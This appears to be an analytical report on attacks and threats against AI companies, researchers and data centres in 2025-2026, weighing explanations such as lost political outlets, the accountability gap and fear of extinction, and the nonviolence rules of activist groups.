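Police were also unsure whether he had acted alone. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported in June that investigators were trying to identify a young woman who they thought might have been an accomplice. She had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to request a late checkout. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, but it means that any description of him as a lone attacker is provisional.

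Police made separate arrests over gunfire a few days after the firebombing. The timing drew attention to the arrests, but it doesn't establish a connection with AI or Moreno-Gama.

### Threats against employees

Threats of violence were more common than attacks. On 15 April a man got into Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco and handed over an envelope he said was for one of the company's executives. He said the executive was in danger of being killed and that he wanted to warn him. The incident ended without force or an arrest, according to the Wall Street Journal's July investigation, as summarised in Il Post's *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026). It is unclear from the published details whether his words were a threat, a sincere warning or a symptom of illness.

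Besides the police calls over threats to employees, the Journal reported that some people had applied for jobs at AI companies, sometimes under false names, and then posted hateful messages and threatened executives and staff. These reports are the best evidence that hostility has reached employees below the executive level. But the Journal did not report how many of the threatened employees were researchers, and receptionists or recruiters may be easier to contact than scientists.

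Liferaft, a company that monitors the internet for corporate security departments, found that threats against AI executives and data centres rose sevenfold between late February and May 2026. The increase is large enough to take seriously, but without the underlying numbers, it could be a rise from ten threats to seventy or from a thousand to seven thousand. The period also includes the attack on Altman, which gave people a reason to post about violence. Liferaft has a commercial interest in such figures because they make its monitoring more attractive to customers.

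The Soufan Center surveyed social media and found that the most common threat was sabotage of data centres, and that local officials were often the target of abusive campaigns. Only a small but growing number of the comments it examined were violent. After the attack on Altman, it found a limited but notable number of messages supporting the attacker, far fewer than after Thompson's killing.

Companies have responded by spending more on protection. Il Post reports that nearly 40% of leading technology companies reported spending on executives' security in 2025, up from about 27% four years earlier. That protection now extends to managers known for their central role in developing new AI systems. Some of these managers are likely to be researchers by training, so companies evidently think the danger could reach technical leaders as well as chief executives.

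### The vandalism in Montreal

In mid-September 2026 vandals smashed the windows of a building belonging to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and sprayed graffiti on its walls, including the message "burn the data centers". They also damaged the nearby building of an AI company that police did not name. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that police believed about ten people took part. Officers found a 25-year-old woman near the scene, questioned her and released her without conditions.

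This is the clearest attack on a place where AI researchers work. It was an attack on property, and Wilkins describes no attempt to find or hurt anyone. The headline's "ransack" overstates the damage police described, which was broken windows and graffiti.

Mila was an odd target for vandals who wanted to stop dangerous AI, because its founder, Yoshua Bengio, signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. They may not have known this, or may have thought it made no difference.

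### Cases with a weaker link to AI

Several other incidents involve technology but have only a slight connection with AI, and counting them would make the record look larger.

The biggest of these campaigns targeted Tesla. In spring 2025 anarchists circulated a call to attack the company as a symbol of surveillance and of environmental harm presented as green innovation, and arsonists and vandals then struck dealerships in several European cities. Lubrano notes that the attacks coincided with widespread lawful protests against Elon Musk's role in the US government, which made the two hard to tell apart. Tesla develops AI for its cars, but anger at Musk's politics explains the attacks at least as well. Later that year anarchists targeting the technology industry in general burned electricity pylons near the Adlershof technology park in Berlin and cut off power to tens of thousands of households.

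The Soufan Center (2025) reported that demonstrators in Nepal set fire to a data centre in Kathmandu during protests in 2025 and disrupted internet access across the country. It was not an AI data centre, and the Center linked the wider unrest to corruption, inequality and unemployment. But it is the only recent case in which a mass protest, rather than an individual or a small group, destroyed a data centre.

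In June 2026 the FBI said it had disrupted a plot to attack a martial arts event outside the White House. According to an affidavit, one suspect had been in contact with a group whose many grievances included data centres "taking up all the water in communities". The evidence does not suggest that AI was the reason for the plot.

Some specialists also include the Zizians, a small American group with roots in communities concerned about the risks of AI. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* mentions them in its history of anti-technology extremism. US prosecutors have charged people associated with the group over two killings in January 2025. The victims were a border agent and a landlord, neither of whom worked on AI.

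### Who attacked whom

Without these weaker cases, nine incidents remain that have at least a plausible link to AI. This count excludes the threats to employees that the Journal described in general terms, because nobody has published how many there were.

| Target | Lone person | Clandestine cell or small group | Member of a mass organisation acting for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named researcher | None | None | None |
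| Company staff in general | Threat to OpenAI, November 2025 | None | None |
| Executive | Altman's home, April 2026; envelope at Anthropic, April 2026 | None | None |
| Public official | Gibson's home, April 2026 (attacker not identified) | None | None |
| Research building | None | Pisa, April 2026; Montreal, September 2026 | None |
| Data centre or power supply | None | Meudon, November 2025; Berlin, January 2026 | None |
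| No specific target reported | Arrest in Rome, April 2026 | None | None |

None of the nine incidents was aimed at a named researcher. The threat to OpenAI's staff, the fire in Pisa and the vandalism in Montreal could have affected researchers as a group. Moreno-Gama's alleged threat to kill everyone in OpenAI's headquarters would also have included researchers, but the table lists his case under executives because he went to Altman's home first.

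No known attacker acted for a mass organisation. Two of the men had been involved with small campaign groups, but neither is known to have acted on a group's behalf. AFP also found that the attackers had no demonstrable ties to one another and did not claim to belong to any shared organisation. Lubrano told AFP that calling them "lone wolves" is still misleading, because they belong to an online world where they find ideas and encouragement. That is a fair objection to describing them as isolated, but belonging to an online community does not mean that a movement directed them.

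In these nine cases, people who apparently acted alone attacked individuals, while groups damaged buildings and power supplies. Lubrano describes the same two kinds of attack in earlier anti-technology violence and thinks both will continue. If the pattern holds, researchers are at greater risk from a lone attacker with a fixed idea than from the clandestine networks that have caused most of the damage. But nine cases is a very small sample, and police have not publicly identified the attackers in most of them. If a local group carried out the Indianapolis shooting, for example, it would be the first case of a group attacking a person.

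### Why the count is uncertain

Lubrano points out that there is no comprehensive database of anti-technology violence, and that existing databases often file such attacks under labels such as "anarchist" or "environmentalist". Even Kaczynski, who mainly opposed modern technology, is often listed as an environmentalist. Researchers who re-examined old cases would probably find more that involved AI. They would also have to decide how prominent AI must be in an attacker's motives for a case to count, which the Berlin case shows is difficult.

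Motives are often unknown. In *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026), ISD, a research institute that studies extremism, could link only 35 incidents, or 48% of the total, to an extremist ideology or to online subcultures that celebrate violence for its own sake. Those subcultures accounted for 16 incidents and supporters of Islamic State for six. Some AI-related cases may be hidden among the incidents with no clear motive, but the known AI cases are few by comparison. Only one of the nine, the threat to OpenAI, took place in the United States in 2025.

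Small numbers also make trends look dramatic. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, claimed in 2025 that left-wing terrorism in the United States was on course for historically high levels. Just Security's *Correctly Assessing Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (2025) objected that the claim rested on five plots and attacks over nearly seven months, which the CSIS data presented as a 400% increase on the previous year. The same caution applies to trends in AI violence. Five of the nine cases fell between 3 and 15 April 2026, so a count would have suggested a minor problem if it ended in March and a crisis if it covered only April. *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026), by a co-author of the CSIS study, examines the violence so far and what the emergence of earlier terrorist causes suggests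 about its future.

Uneven publicity also distorts the record. An attack on a famous executive is international news, while a threatening email to a little-known engineer may never be reported outside the company. Employers have good reasons to keep such threats quiet, since publicity can frighten staff and encourage imitators. The lack of reported attacks on named researchers is fairly good evidence that serious violence against them has been rare, because police and reporters would probably have noticed it. It is much weaker evidence that harassment has been rare, since harassment could be common without anyone outside the companies knowing.

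## The view that opposition will stay within ordinary politics

Opponents of AI can object to a data centre before a zoning board, campaign against it in a local ballot, challenge it in court or ask a legislature to ban new ones. In 2025 and 2026 they often won. People who are getting results this way have little reason to attack anyone, since an attack could put them in prison and discredit their cause. The organised groups that most fear AI also forbid violence. On this view, the attacks of April 2026 were the work of a few individuals, and anger at AI will mostly produce votes, lawsuits and laws.

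### Why winning keeps people moderate

Experiments on protest give this view some support. Psychologists combined nine of them, with 1,663 participants who cared about causes such as the environment, immigration or abortion. Participants imagined that they had protested by conventional or radical means, and then learned that their movement had succeeded or failed. Those who learned of a failure were more likely to endorse radical tactics, but also more likely to stop identifying with the movement. Failure therefore seems to push some people out of politics and others towards radical tactics.

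For *Repeated and incontrovertible collective action failure leads to protester disengagement and radicalisation* (2024), Thomas, Ye and colleagues used these results to build a computer simulation. In each round, an authority tells simulated protesters whether their latest protest succeeded. Those told it failed can still see it as a success if they are strongly committed or if enough of the people around them see it that way. Each then decides whether to protest again, and whether to use conventional or radical methods. When the authority was responsive and protesters could dispute their failures, a moderate movement survived. When failure was repeated and undeniable, the population stopped protesting but was prepared to use radical methods if it started again.

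The simulation projects the experiments' implications over time and does not describe a real movement. Its "radical" methods also include civil disobedience, which poses little danger to researchers. But survey data from Chile are consistent with its results. Villagrán (2025), in *The influence of Political trust on the acceptance of Violence*, followed Chileans from 2016 to 2019, a period that ended in mass protests, and found that people became more tolerant of violent protest tactics as their trust in politics declined. Tolerating violence is very different from committing it. Still, if these findings apply to AI, a council that rejects a data centre also gives its residents a reason to use the council again.

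### What the groups forbid

In PauseAI's *Protesters Code of Conduct*, protesters promise to avoid physical and verbal aggression, obey the law and report threatening behaviour to organisers or the police. It gives the practical reason that violence is "the quickest way to undermine our message". PauseAI's *Code of Conduct*, which also covers its online forums, prohibits threats, including the sharing of private information. That rule matters to researchers because publishing a home address makes other kinds of attack easier. Penalties range from an informal conversation to a permanent ban and, where appropriate, a report to the authorities.

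PauseAI US is stricter still. After the lockdown described in WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, the group said its volunteers must sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and obey the law. Organisers inspect protest signs and reject any that might suggest violence, such as those with pictures of blood. One volunteer's job is to make sure nobody blocks the pavement.

Stop AI calls itself a "non-violent civil resistance organization", meaning it rules out violence but accepts some lawbreaking. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reported that Reichstadter and another member were awaiting trial over nonviolent protests at OpenAI's headquarters.

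Stop AI had to enforce its nonviolence rule against Kirchner in November 2025, after he allegedly assaulted a colleague who had refused him access to the group's money. According to Futurism, he told the colleague that the "nonviolence ship has sailed for me". The group said it kept the money from him, expelled him, told the police he might be dangerous and alerted security staff at the main AI companies. It also named him in a public statement. Some members later said they were more worried about his health than about public safety, and he may never have intended to hurt anyone. Even so, the group's decision to warn the companies it was trying to shut down is strong evidence that it did not tolerate violence.

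The groups also responded quickly to the firebombing of Altman's home. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), issued the same day, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible". PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned all violence, intimidation and harassment, and described the group's contact with the suspect, Moreno-Gama. He had posted 34 messages on its public forum over about two years. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had found one ambiguous and warned him about it. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as the group usually does when it bans someone, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

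Later in 2026 PauseAI went further and publicly withdrew its endorsement of the leaders of PauseAI US. Readers commenting on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* quote PauseAI as saying that attacks on people's character conflicted with its commitment to nonviolence, and that the problem was people's actions. Some readers found this absurd, since a person's actions are evidence of their character. Others thought that shaming people might make violence more likely.

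The dispute directly concerned AI researchers. Readers there quote Elmore of PauseAI US as saying that it is "wrong to work for the AI companies", and one says she has called for a "Nuremberg trial" of all their employees, including safety researchers. A defender of prosecutions replied that societies hold trials so that people do not take revenge themselves. Critics objected that the phrase suggests punishing people under laws passed after they acted, and that it would discourage sympathetic researchers from helping the movement. Opposition that stays entirely within ordinary politics could still lead to the prosecution of researchers.

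### Whether violence would hurt the cause

Nonviolent activists, including members of Stop AI, like to cite *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a study in which Stephan and Chenoweth compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. They found that 53% of the nonviolent campaigns had succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. Campaigns that won significant concessions but fell short of their goal counted as limited successes.

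The political scientists say the gap exists partly because more people will join a campaign that does not ask them to kill or risk being killed. Repression is also more likely to backfire when its victims are unarmed. Among campaigns that governments met with force, the nonviolent ones were more than six times as likely to succeed fully. Soldiers and officials may also find it easier to change sides when protesters are not trying to kill them. Security forces defected in 52% of successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of successful violent ones, but nonviolence had no significant effect on defections in a separate statistical test.

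Nonviolent campaigns have become less successful since then. Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy* reports Chenoweth's later finding that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions had succeeded since 2010. But only 8% of violent ones had, so the advantage of nonviolence grew from about two to one to about four to one. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth attributes the decline to smarter government responses and to changes in the movements themselves.

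Much of this may not apply to AI. Almost all the campaigns in the dataset sought to overthrow a government, end a foreign occupation or win independence. Stephan and Chenoweth deliberately left out social and economic campaigns such as the American civil rights movement, which are much closer to a campaign for AI regulation. An AI company does not depend on soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. The violent campaigns were mostly armed insurgencies, so their failure rate is weak evidence of what one person with a firebomb might achieve.

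The figures have weaknesses even for revolutions. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their data may be missing nonviolent movements that were crushed early, which would make nonviolence look more successful than it is. A reader of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* suspects that the wider literature is biased because few scholars want to write or approve a paper concluding that violent protest works.

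One part of the explanation does apply to AI, because AI companies depend on skilled employees who can resign, speak publicly or advise the other side. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* says that the group's chief executive and many of its staff and volunteers used to work in the industry. Other researchers are less likely to follow if they fear that the movement wants to hurt them. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* adds that after an attack, AI companies would probably stop giving safety advocates access to their leaders. An attack on a data centre could also cut off hospitals and emergency services that share its computers, and the paper predicts that the resulting anger would destroy public sympathy. Other opponents of AI fear that governments would use an attack to justify a crackdown, and that international agreement would become harder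 if governments came to see AI as a security matter.

### When extremists help the moderates

Studies of the "radical flank", a movement's more extreme wing, suggest that violence may not always harm a cause. An attack might make the whole movement look dangerous, or make peaceful groups seem reasonable by comparison.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, with 2,772 participants, on how a radical group affects support for a moderate one. In the second experiment, everyone read about two climate groups. Some participants read that the first group held peaceful marches, and others read that it damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. Everyone read the same description of the second group, which was always peaceful. Participants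 who had read about the stone-throwers supported the second group slightly more, with an average score of 73 instead of 69, and were more willing to act on its behalf. The first experiment, on animal rights groups, had a similar result. Support for the peaceful group depended on the other group's tactics, and little or not at all on how extreme that group's demands were.

The violence made a peaceful group slightly more popular and sharply reduced support for the violent group itself. It did not significantly change support for climate policy, which the attackers wanted to advance.

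The evidence from outside the laboratory is inconsistent. Simpson and his co-authors found little evidence that radicals harm moderates. They cite several correlational studies that link radical flanks to more support for moderates, and work by Chenoweth and Kurt Schock that found no effect either way. Cause and effect are hard to separate in real movements, because a small faction may turn to violence when a moderate rival is attracting all the support.

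The experiments may also exaggerate the benefit. Participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which encouraged comparison. Real movements have opponents who try to blur the difference, and Simpson and his colleagues expect the benefit to shrink or reverse if those opponents succeed. This is a serious risk for PauseAI, which complained that online commentators had called Moreno-Gama a "PauseAI activist". The experiments also did not test public reactions to an attempted murder.

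Organisations have a good reason to avoid violence, because the group that uses it bears most of the backlash. That reason is much weaker for a person who belongs to no group, or who would accept being hated if it helped the cause.

### People on the edges

PauseAI's rules could not restrain Moreno-Gama because he was hardly a member. He attended no events and took part in no campaigns, and PauseAI says that no organisation can control everyone who joins a public forum. That is true, and it makes the rules less reassuring. According to Goldman, he posted on the forum in December 2025 that "it's time to actually act". Many peaceful campaigners could have written the same thing, and moderators who banned people for it would exclude many of them.

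Banning people can also cut them off from organisers who might talk them out of violence. PauseAI says that peaceful movements make the world safer because the alternative is desperate individuals with nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI likewise told Goldman that organisers give people "something other than violence to do". The warning that drove Moreno-Gama away from Stop AI's forum ended whatever chance the group had to dissuade him, though letting him continue might have exposed others to his ideas. Telling the police about a worrying member, as Stop AI did with Kirchner, avoids some of this problem, but organisers must recognise the danger in time.

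Kirchner's case is harder to reconcile with this view, because he was a founder and had often declared his commitment to nonviolence. Belonging to a disciplined group did not preserve that commitment. The group's discipline worked only in that his colleagues acted when he changed his mind.

People outside the organised groups may show less restraint, since they have signed no pledge and no organiser can expel them. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* notes that AI safety insiders condemned the attack on Altman, while some members of the public who dislike AI celebrated it.

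### If the outlets close

Political outlets work best for people whose complaints have the least to do with researchers. A resident who objects to noise or electricity prices can win completely when a council refuses permission for a data centre. Someone who expects AI to cause human extinction gains little from that decision, because the company can build elsewhere and its researchers can carry on. Only national laws or an international agreement would satisfy such a person, and those take years. Someone who believes only months are left may consider a legislature useless even if it is open to persuasion. PauseAI acknowledges that some frightened people have "lost faith in the democratic process".

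Opponents would lose some political outlets that now work if Congress passed the single federal law that Leading the Future wants, which would override state rules on AI. Such a law would not necessarily affect local decisions about land, so residents might keep most of their power. Campaigners who want safety rules for frontier models would lose the state legislatures, where they have had more success than in Congress. Many of them would see a strict national standard as a victory, but a law that cancelled state rules without replacing them would be much more like the undeniable failure in the simulation by Thomas and colleagues.

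Their results also suggest that the danger might be hard to see at first. The simulated protesters went quiet after repeated defeats, so an observer counting demonstrations would have concluded that the anger had passed. Leaders can make this outcome less likely by persuading supporters that a defeat also brought progress, for example by building an organisation. PauseAI's protest code, which asks members to focus on "actionable solutions" under the heading "Action over doom", may help for the same reason.

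Supporters of this view can always say that an attacker was never really part of the movement, so a fair test needs predictions made in advance. If effective legal ways to object keep people from violence, attacks should be less common where opponents have recently won, and should become rarer if Congress passes a strong safety law. It would count against the view if attacks continued at the same rate after such a law, or if a campaign group knowingly kept a member who advocated violence. An attack planned by several active members of a supposedly nonviolent group would be stronger evidence against it. No such attack has come to light, but the shooting at Ron Gibson's home in Indianapolis already fits the view poorly. It arose from a dispute over a data centre, and opponents of data centres have more ways to object, and a better record of winning, than opponents in any other area of AI politics.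 The shooter has not been identified, so nobody can say whether that person had tried any of those ways first.

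## The view that AI creates conditions for violence against its makers

In April 2026, Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a scholar of political violence at the Royal Military College of Canada, published a theory that AI is creating the conditions in which political violence has begun before: a technology seems to do serious harm, people see no legitimate way to get redress, and they can identify someone who helped to build or introduce it. He argues that opponents of AI may give up on politics because it is too slow, and he thinks attackers might target AI researchers, among others. His theory concerns AI's effect on society, whereas most research on AI and terrorism is about how terrorists might use AI.

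### Lubrano's earlier account

Veilleux-Lepage built on Lubrano's *Stop the Machines* (2025), a study of resistance to technology since the industrial revolution, which identifies three recurring fears. People fear for their material security when machines threaten their trade. They fear for what Lubrano calls their ontological security, roughly their sense of who they are and where they belong, when technology comes between them and other people or nature. Some also see technology as an existential threat to humanity, and Lubrano thinks the most violent opposition grows out of this last fear.

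Anti-technology extremism is the belief that modern technology, or a part of it such as AI, must be destroyed, with violence if necessary. Lubrano finds it among three kinds of extremists who otherwise have little in common. Insurrectionary anarchists think a technological elite is building a "prison-society". Eco-extremists identify with wild nature and want revenge on civilised people in general. Eco-fascists believe that technology cuts a people off from its land and weakens the white race.

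All three see technology as a single "megamachine" in which people are parts. Someone who believes this has no reason to spare a researcher for refusing military contracts or working on safety, since safer AI would still be part of the machine. But Lubrano writes that anarchists tend to avoid lethal violence, with some exceptions, and in 2025 he still considered anti-technology extremists a fringe movement.

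Veilleux-Lepage departs from this account in three ways. He treats AI separately from other technologies because it is spreading unusually fast and a few companies control it. He expects AI to produce attackers outside the three milieus, including people with no organisation or settled ideology. He adds a mechanism, the accountability gap, to explain how people choose whom to blame.

The incidents of 2025 and 2026 partly support his expectation about new kinds of attackers. Anarchists claimed the attacks in Meudon, Berlin and Pisa, as Lubrano's account would suggest. But Lubrano wrote in May 2026 that the attacks on the homes of Altman and Gibson show that people without ties to a particular ideology or network can also commit anti-technology violence. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) likewise separates people whose sole aim is to destroy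 a technology such as AI from extremists for whom hostility to technology is one theme among several. Abrams goes further and argues that AI is now producing a distinct worldview that can lead to violence without any older ideology, though so few cases are limited evidence for this.

### Three domains of grievance

The first of Veilleux-Lepage's three domains, the economic order, concerns who loses and who profits from AI. Earlier automation mostly affected manual and mid-skilled workers in particular regions, whereas AI threatens people at the start of careers in law, finance and software. They may lose status as well as income, since a program that can do their job implies that their skill was never worth much. Veilleux-Lepage cites research finding that a sense of declining status predicted support for the radical right better than material position did.

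This domain also includes data centres. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* cites US Department of Energy figures showing that data centres used about 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023 and could use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. People who live nearby bear much of the burden, while the benefits are national or global.

The second domain, state and institutional power, covers governments that fail to control AI and governments that use it against people. Veilleux-Lepage's main example of a government using AI against people is Lavender, a system that reportedly marked about 37,000 Palestinians as targets for the Israeli army. Humans reportedly had about 20 seconds to approve each strike. The army denies that it kept a kill list. Veilleux-Lepage also places fear of extinction in this domain, because that fear becomes a grievance when people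 decide that no government will restrain AI companies in time.

The third domain, social and personal life, includes loneliness, loss of identity and direct injury, such as a suicide that a family blames on a chatbot. Any violence in such a case might come from a grieving relative. Megan Garcia, the best-known bereaved parent, has so far responded with a lawsuit and Senate testimony.

The nine incidents since 2025 with a plausible link to AI are spread unevenly across these domains.

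| Domain | Typical grievances | Incidents that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Economic order | Job losses, concentrated wealth, electricity and water use | Berlin power cables; Gibson's home |
| State and institutional power | Surveillance, AI weapons, weak regulation, extinction | Meudon; Pisa; Altman's home; possibly the threat to OpenAI |
| Social and personal life | Loneliness, loss of identity, harm from chatbots | None |
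| Unclear, or wider than AI | Unknown motives, hostility to civilisation as a whole | Envelope at Anthropic; Montreal; arrest in Rome |

Four in five Americans think mass unemployment is at least somewhat likely, but no suspect in these cases, and no one claiming responsibility, has cited a job lost to AI. That could change if layoffs increase. So far, the number of people who share a grievance has been a poor guide to whether anyone attacks because of it.

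### The accountability gap

An accountability gap exists when an AI system contributes to a harm and no identifiable person is responsible for it. Suppose the software a government agency uses to assess benefit claims wrongly rejects a disabled man's claim. The engineers who trained the underlying model have never heard of him. The firm that adapted it followed the agency's specification, the agency's managers trusted the firm, and the clerk who sent the letter had no power to overrule the result. Each can truthfully say they did not decide to cut off his income.

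The scholar Madeleine Clare Elish describes a related problem, the "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a machine he barely controlled. This differs from an accountability gap, in which there is nobody to take the blame.

Veilleux-Lepage argues that anger then moves to the people and places that make AI visible. A model is hard to picture, but people can locate a data centre or a council member who lives nearby. The Counter Extremism Project restates the theory and includes engineers among the people who give AI a physical presence. Researchers fit the description because their names are on papers. Lubrano has since taken up the idea and thinks the gap makes further attacks more likely. His agreement is not independent confirmation, because he cites Veilleux-Lepage's study for the idea and Veilleux-Lepage had endorsed his book.

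The weakest part of the argument is the step from a missing culprit to a human target. Veilleux-Lepage accepts that people are more likely to act on discontent when they can blame a named person. A gap in accountability should therefore make violence less likely, unless people look for a substitute. They might instead blame themselves, their employer, immigrants or the government, or give up. He offers historical analogies for the search for a substitute but doesn't measure how often it happens.

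The gap is also older than AI. In John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath* (1939), a tenant farmer threatens to shoot the man whose tractor is about to knock down his house. The driver explains that his orders come from the bank, which gets its orders from the East, and the farmer cannot work out whom to shoot. Companies and bureaucracies have long spread responsibility in this way. AI may make the problem worse by adding more firms to the chain and a step that nobody can fully explain, but that is a difference of degree, so Veilleux-Lepage overstates it when he says that the gap sets AI apart from earlier technologies.

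His remedy, which the Counter Extremism Project also supports, is clear human responsibility for harmful AI decisions. But if a named culprit makes violence more likely, naming one researcher as responsible for a model could endanger her, particularly if the people it harmed still could not appeal or claim compensation. Making the company legally liable would let them sue without exposing an individual in the same way.

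### Fast technology and slow institutions

Societies usually absorb a disruptive technology through labour law, welfare, schools, professional licensing and regulation, all of which take years or decades to change. Household electrification in the United States also took decades, so these institutions had time to adapt. ChatGPT had 100 million users within months. Veilleux-Lepage calls this mismatch the "tempo problem" and thinks it worsens the grievances in all three domains.

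He argues that speed can lead to violence indirectly. When harm accumulates faster than institutions can deal with it, the people who suffer it may conclude that they have no legitimate way to get help, and a few may then turn to violence. Their belief matters more than whether help is actually available, so someone in a town with a good appeals process could still become an attacker because they think the process is rigged.

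Abrams applies the argument to the United States, where such beliefs have plenty of support. In 2025 only 17% of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time. In a survey that Anthropic published in June 2026, only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. Abrams also blames technology executives' closeness to the Trump administration, which makes it harder for the public to distinguish government from industry. But trust in government has been falling for decades, as she acknowledges, so the decline cannot explain why attacks clustered in April 2026.

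Institutions have acted faster on data centres in some places. Besides New York's moratorium on the largest ones, The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) lists a permanent ban that voters approved in Monterey Park, California, a ban in Amsterdam on new or larger centres until at least 2030, and German rules that confine the biggest new centres to two locations. People who expect to lose their jobs, or who fear extinction, have won nothing comparable.

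The shooting at Gibson's home therefore fits this theory as poorly as it fits the view that winning keeps people moderate, though it is not decisive. Gibson had supported the project less than a week earlier, so its opponents had just lost an important ally or vote, whatever was happening in other cities. Abrams points out that many of his constituents vocally opposed the project and only one turned to violence. They all faced the same council and the same disappointment, so something else must account for the difference.

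### How a lost job could lead to an attack on a researcher

A hypothetical example is a woman of 50 who has assessed insurance claims for twenty years. Her employer buys software that runs on a frontier model, and within a year the company needs four assessors instead of forty. She loses her salary, and no other insurer wants the skill she was proud of.

She asks who did this to her. Her manager blames the budget. The directors say their competitors had already automated, and the software firm says it only sells a tool. The AI company that trained the model did not know she existed. None of them set out to dismiss her in particular or feels responsible.

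She then looks for help. The local retraining scheme has a long waiting list, and her state legislator promises a bill for next year. By now she has a grievance but no one to blame and, as far as she can see, no remedy. One evening she watches the head of an AI company predict on television that the technology will replace millions of office workers. He did not dismiss her either, but he is someone she can identify, he is rich, and he seems to have known this would happen.

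According to the theory, this is when diffuse anger becomes anger at a person. If she wanted to hurt him, she would find that he has bodyguards. She might then settle for someone easier to reach, such as a researcher named on the company's papers. Terrorism scholars call this shift target substitution.

Nearly everyone in her position would stop well short of violence. She might find other work, join a lawsuit, vote for a candidate who promises to tax AI, or stay angry for years and do nothing. Even if she did become violent, she would have more obvious targets than AI researchers. She knows her manager's name and where he parks, but she may never have heard of a single researcher.

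The nearest real case that Veilleux-Lepage offers also involves a workplace. Federal prosecutors accuse a warehouse worker in Ontario, California, of burning down the distribution centre where he worked in April 2026 because of low pay. He did not mention AI. Researchers might not count such an attack as political. ISD classed seven American plots and attacks in 2025, or 9% of its total, as driven by grievance rather than ideology, because the suspects wanted to harm or take revenge on particular people or groups, not to bring about social or political change.

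Economic anger is therefore a greater danger to employers and famous executives than to researchers. The claims assessor would target a scientist only if somebody persuaded her that scientists were to blame.

### Why fear of extinction is different

A person who fears extinction has not yet suffered the harm, so his motive for violence depends on believing that the danger is real and that political action will not come in time. If he stops believing either, he no longer has that motive, whereas the claims assessor would still have lost her job.

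An attacker who wants to prevent a catastrophe may also care more about what a person does than how famous they are, whereas one who wants revenge or publicity needs a symbol of the industry, which favours a well-known chief executive. Veilleux-Lepage expects an attacker bent on prevention to consider infrastructure, supply chains and key personnel whose loss might delay a particular advance. Those personnel could include senior researchers unknown to the public.

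The evidence for this is thin. Daniel Moreno-Gama is the only person charged with an attack that allegedly arose from fear of extinction, and he allegedly listed company leaders and investors. Lubrano quotes him as allegedly writing that if he was going to urge others to kill, "I must lead by example". That fits "propaganda of the deed", the old anarchist idea that a violent act can inspire imitators, which works best with a well-known victim. His alleged target was symbolic, even though his fear was about the future.

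Killing a researcher would also be a poor way to slow AI down, because colleagues could continue the work and several companies are pursuing similar systems with similar methods. But an attacker may overlook this and assume that individual researchers are indispensable. Lubrano reports that researchers have already faced threats, usually justified on the similar grounds that they play a crucial role in sustaining technological civilisation.

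The accountability gap explains little about attackers who think AI will kill everyone. They can easily find people to blame, because the companies announce what they are building and some of their leaders have called it dangerous. A belief that politics has failed explains the best-known attack on an AI company's leader better than the accountability gap does, even though the gap is supposed to distinguish this theory from Lubrano's.

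### Many grievances and few attacks

Veilleux-Lepage himself raises the most serious objection, which is that if these conditions caused violence, there should be far more of it. Hundreds of millions of people have the anxieties, frustrations and injuries he describes, but when he wrote, fewer than a handful of alleged attackers had acted on a grievance about AI.

Incidents are rare compared with the number of Americans who worry about AI. If 52% of the country's roughly 270 million adults are more concerned than excited about AI, that is about 140 million people. Four of the nine incidents took place in the United States, or one for every 35 million worried adults. Incidents are also rare relative to the number of people with much stronger beliefs. If 17% of the roughly 152 million Americans who voted for Trump or Harris in 2024 think it almost certain that AI will destroy humanity, that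 is about 26 million people. Only two incidents, the attack on Altman's home and the threat to OpenAI, are likely connected to that fear.

McCauley and Moskalenko's estimate for jihadists was far higher, at about one in a hundred. But they started with people who said suicide bombing could be justified, and someone can be certain that AI will kill everyone without approving of any violence.

Threats are more common than attacks but still rare compared with opposition. In the year to July 2026, The Soufan Center found hundreds of posts and comments about data centres containing threatening language, mainly on X and Reddit. These were a small fraction of the hostile commentary. Counts of public posts do not include threats sent privately, and even a few threats can do real damage. In May the treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, where a developer was building a disputed data centre, announced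 her resignation and cited death threats.

The Soufan Center also reports that in July, Extinction Rebellion activists in the Netherlands threw balloons containing hydrogen peroxide and acetic acid at a Microsoft data centre. Counting this as an attack rather than a protest would add a tenth incident, the first by an organised campaign group, but would barely change the ratio.

Veilleux-Lepage replies that he is describing necessary conditions for this violence, not sufficient ones. He argues that widespread grievance creates a pool of people, and other processes then radicalise a few of them. He cites McCauley and Moskalenko's distinction between radical opinion and radical action. This answers the charge that he should expect mass violence, but it also makes his claim much weaker, because nobody would dispute that an attack motivated by a grievance about AI requires someone with such a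 grievance. He also counts imagined harms as grievances, so the condition is easy to meet.

### What the theory can predict

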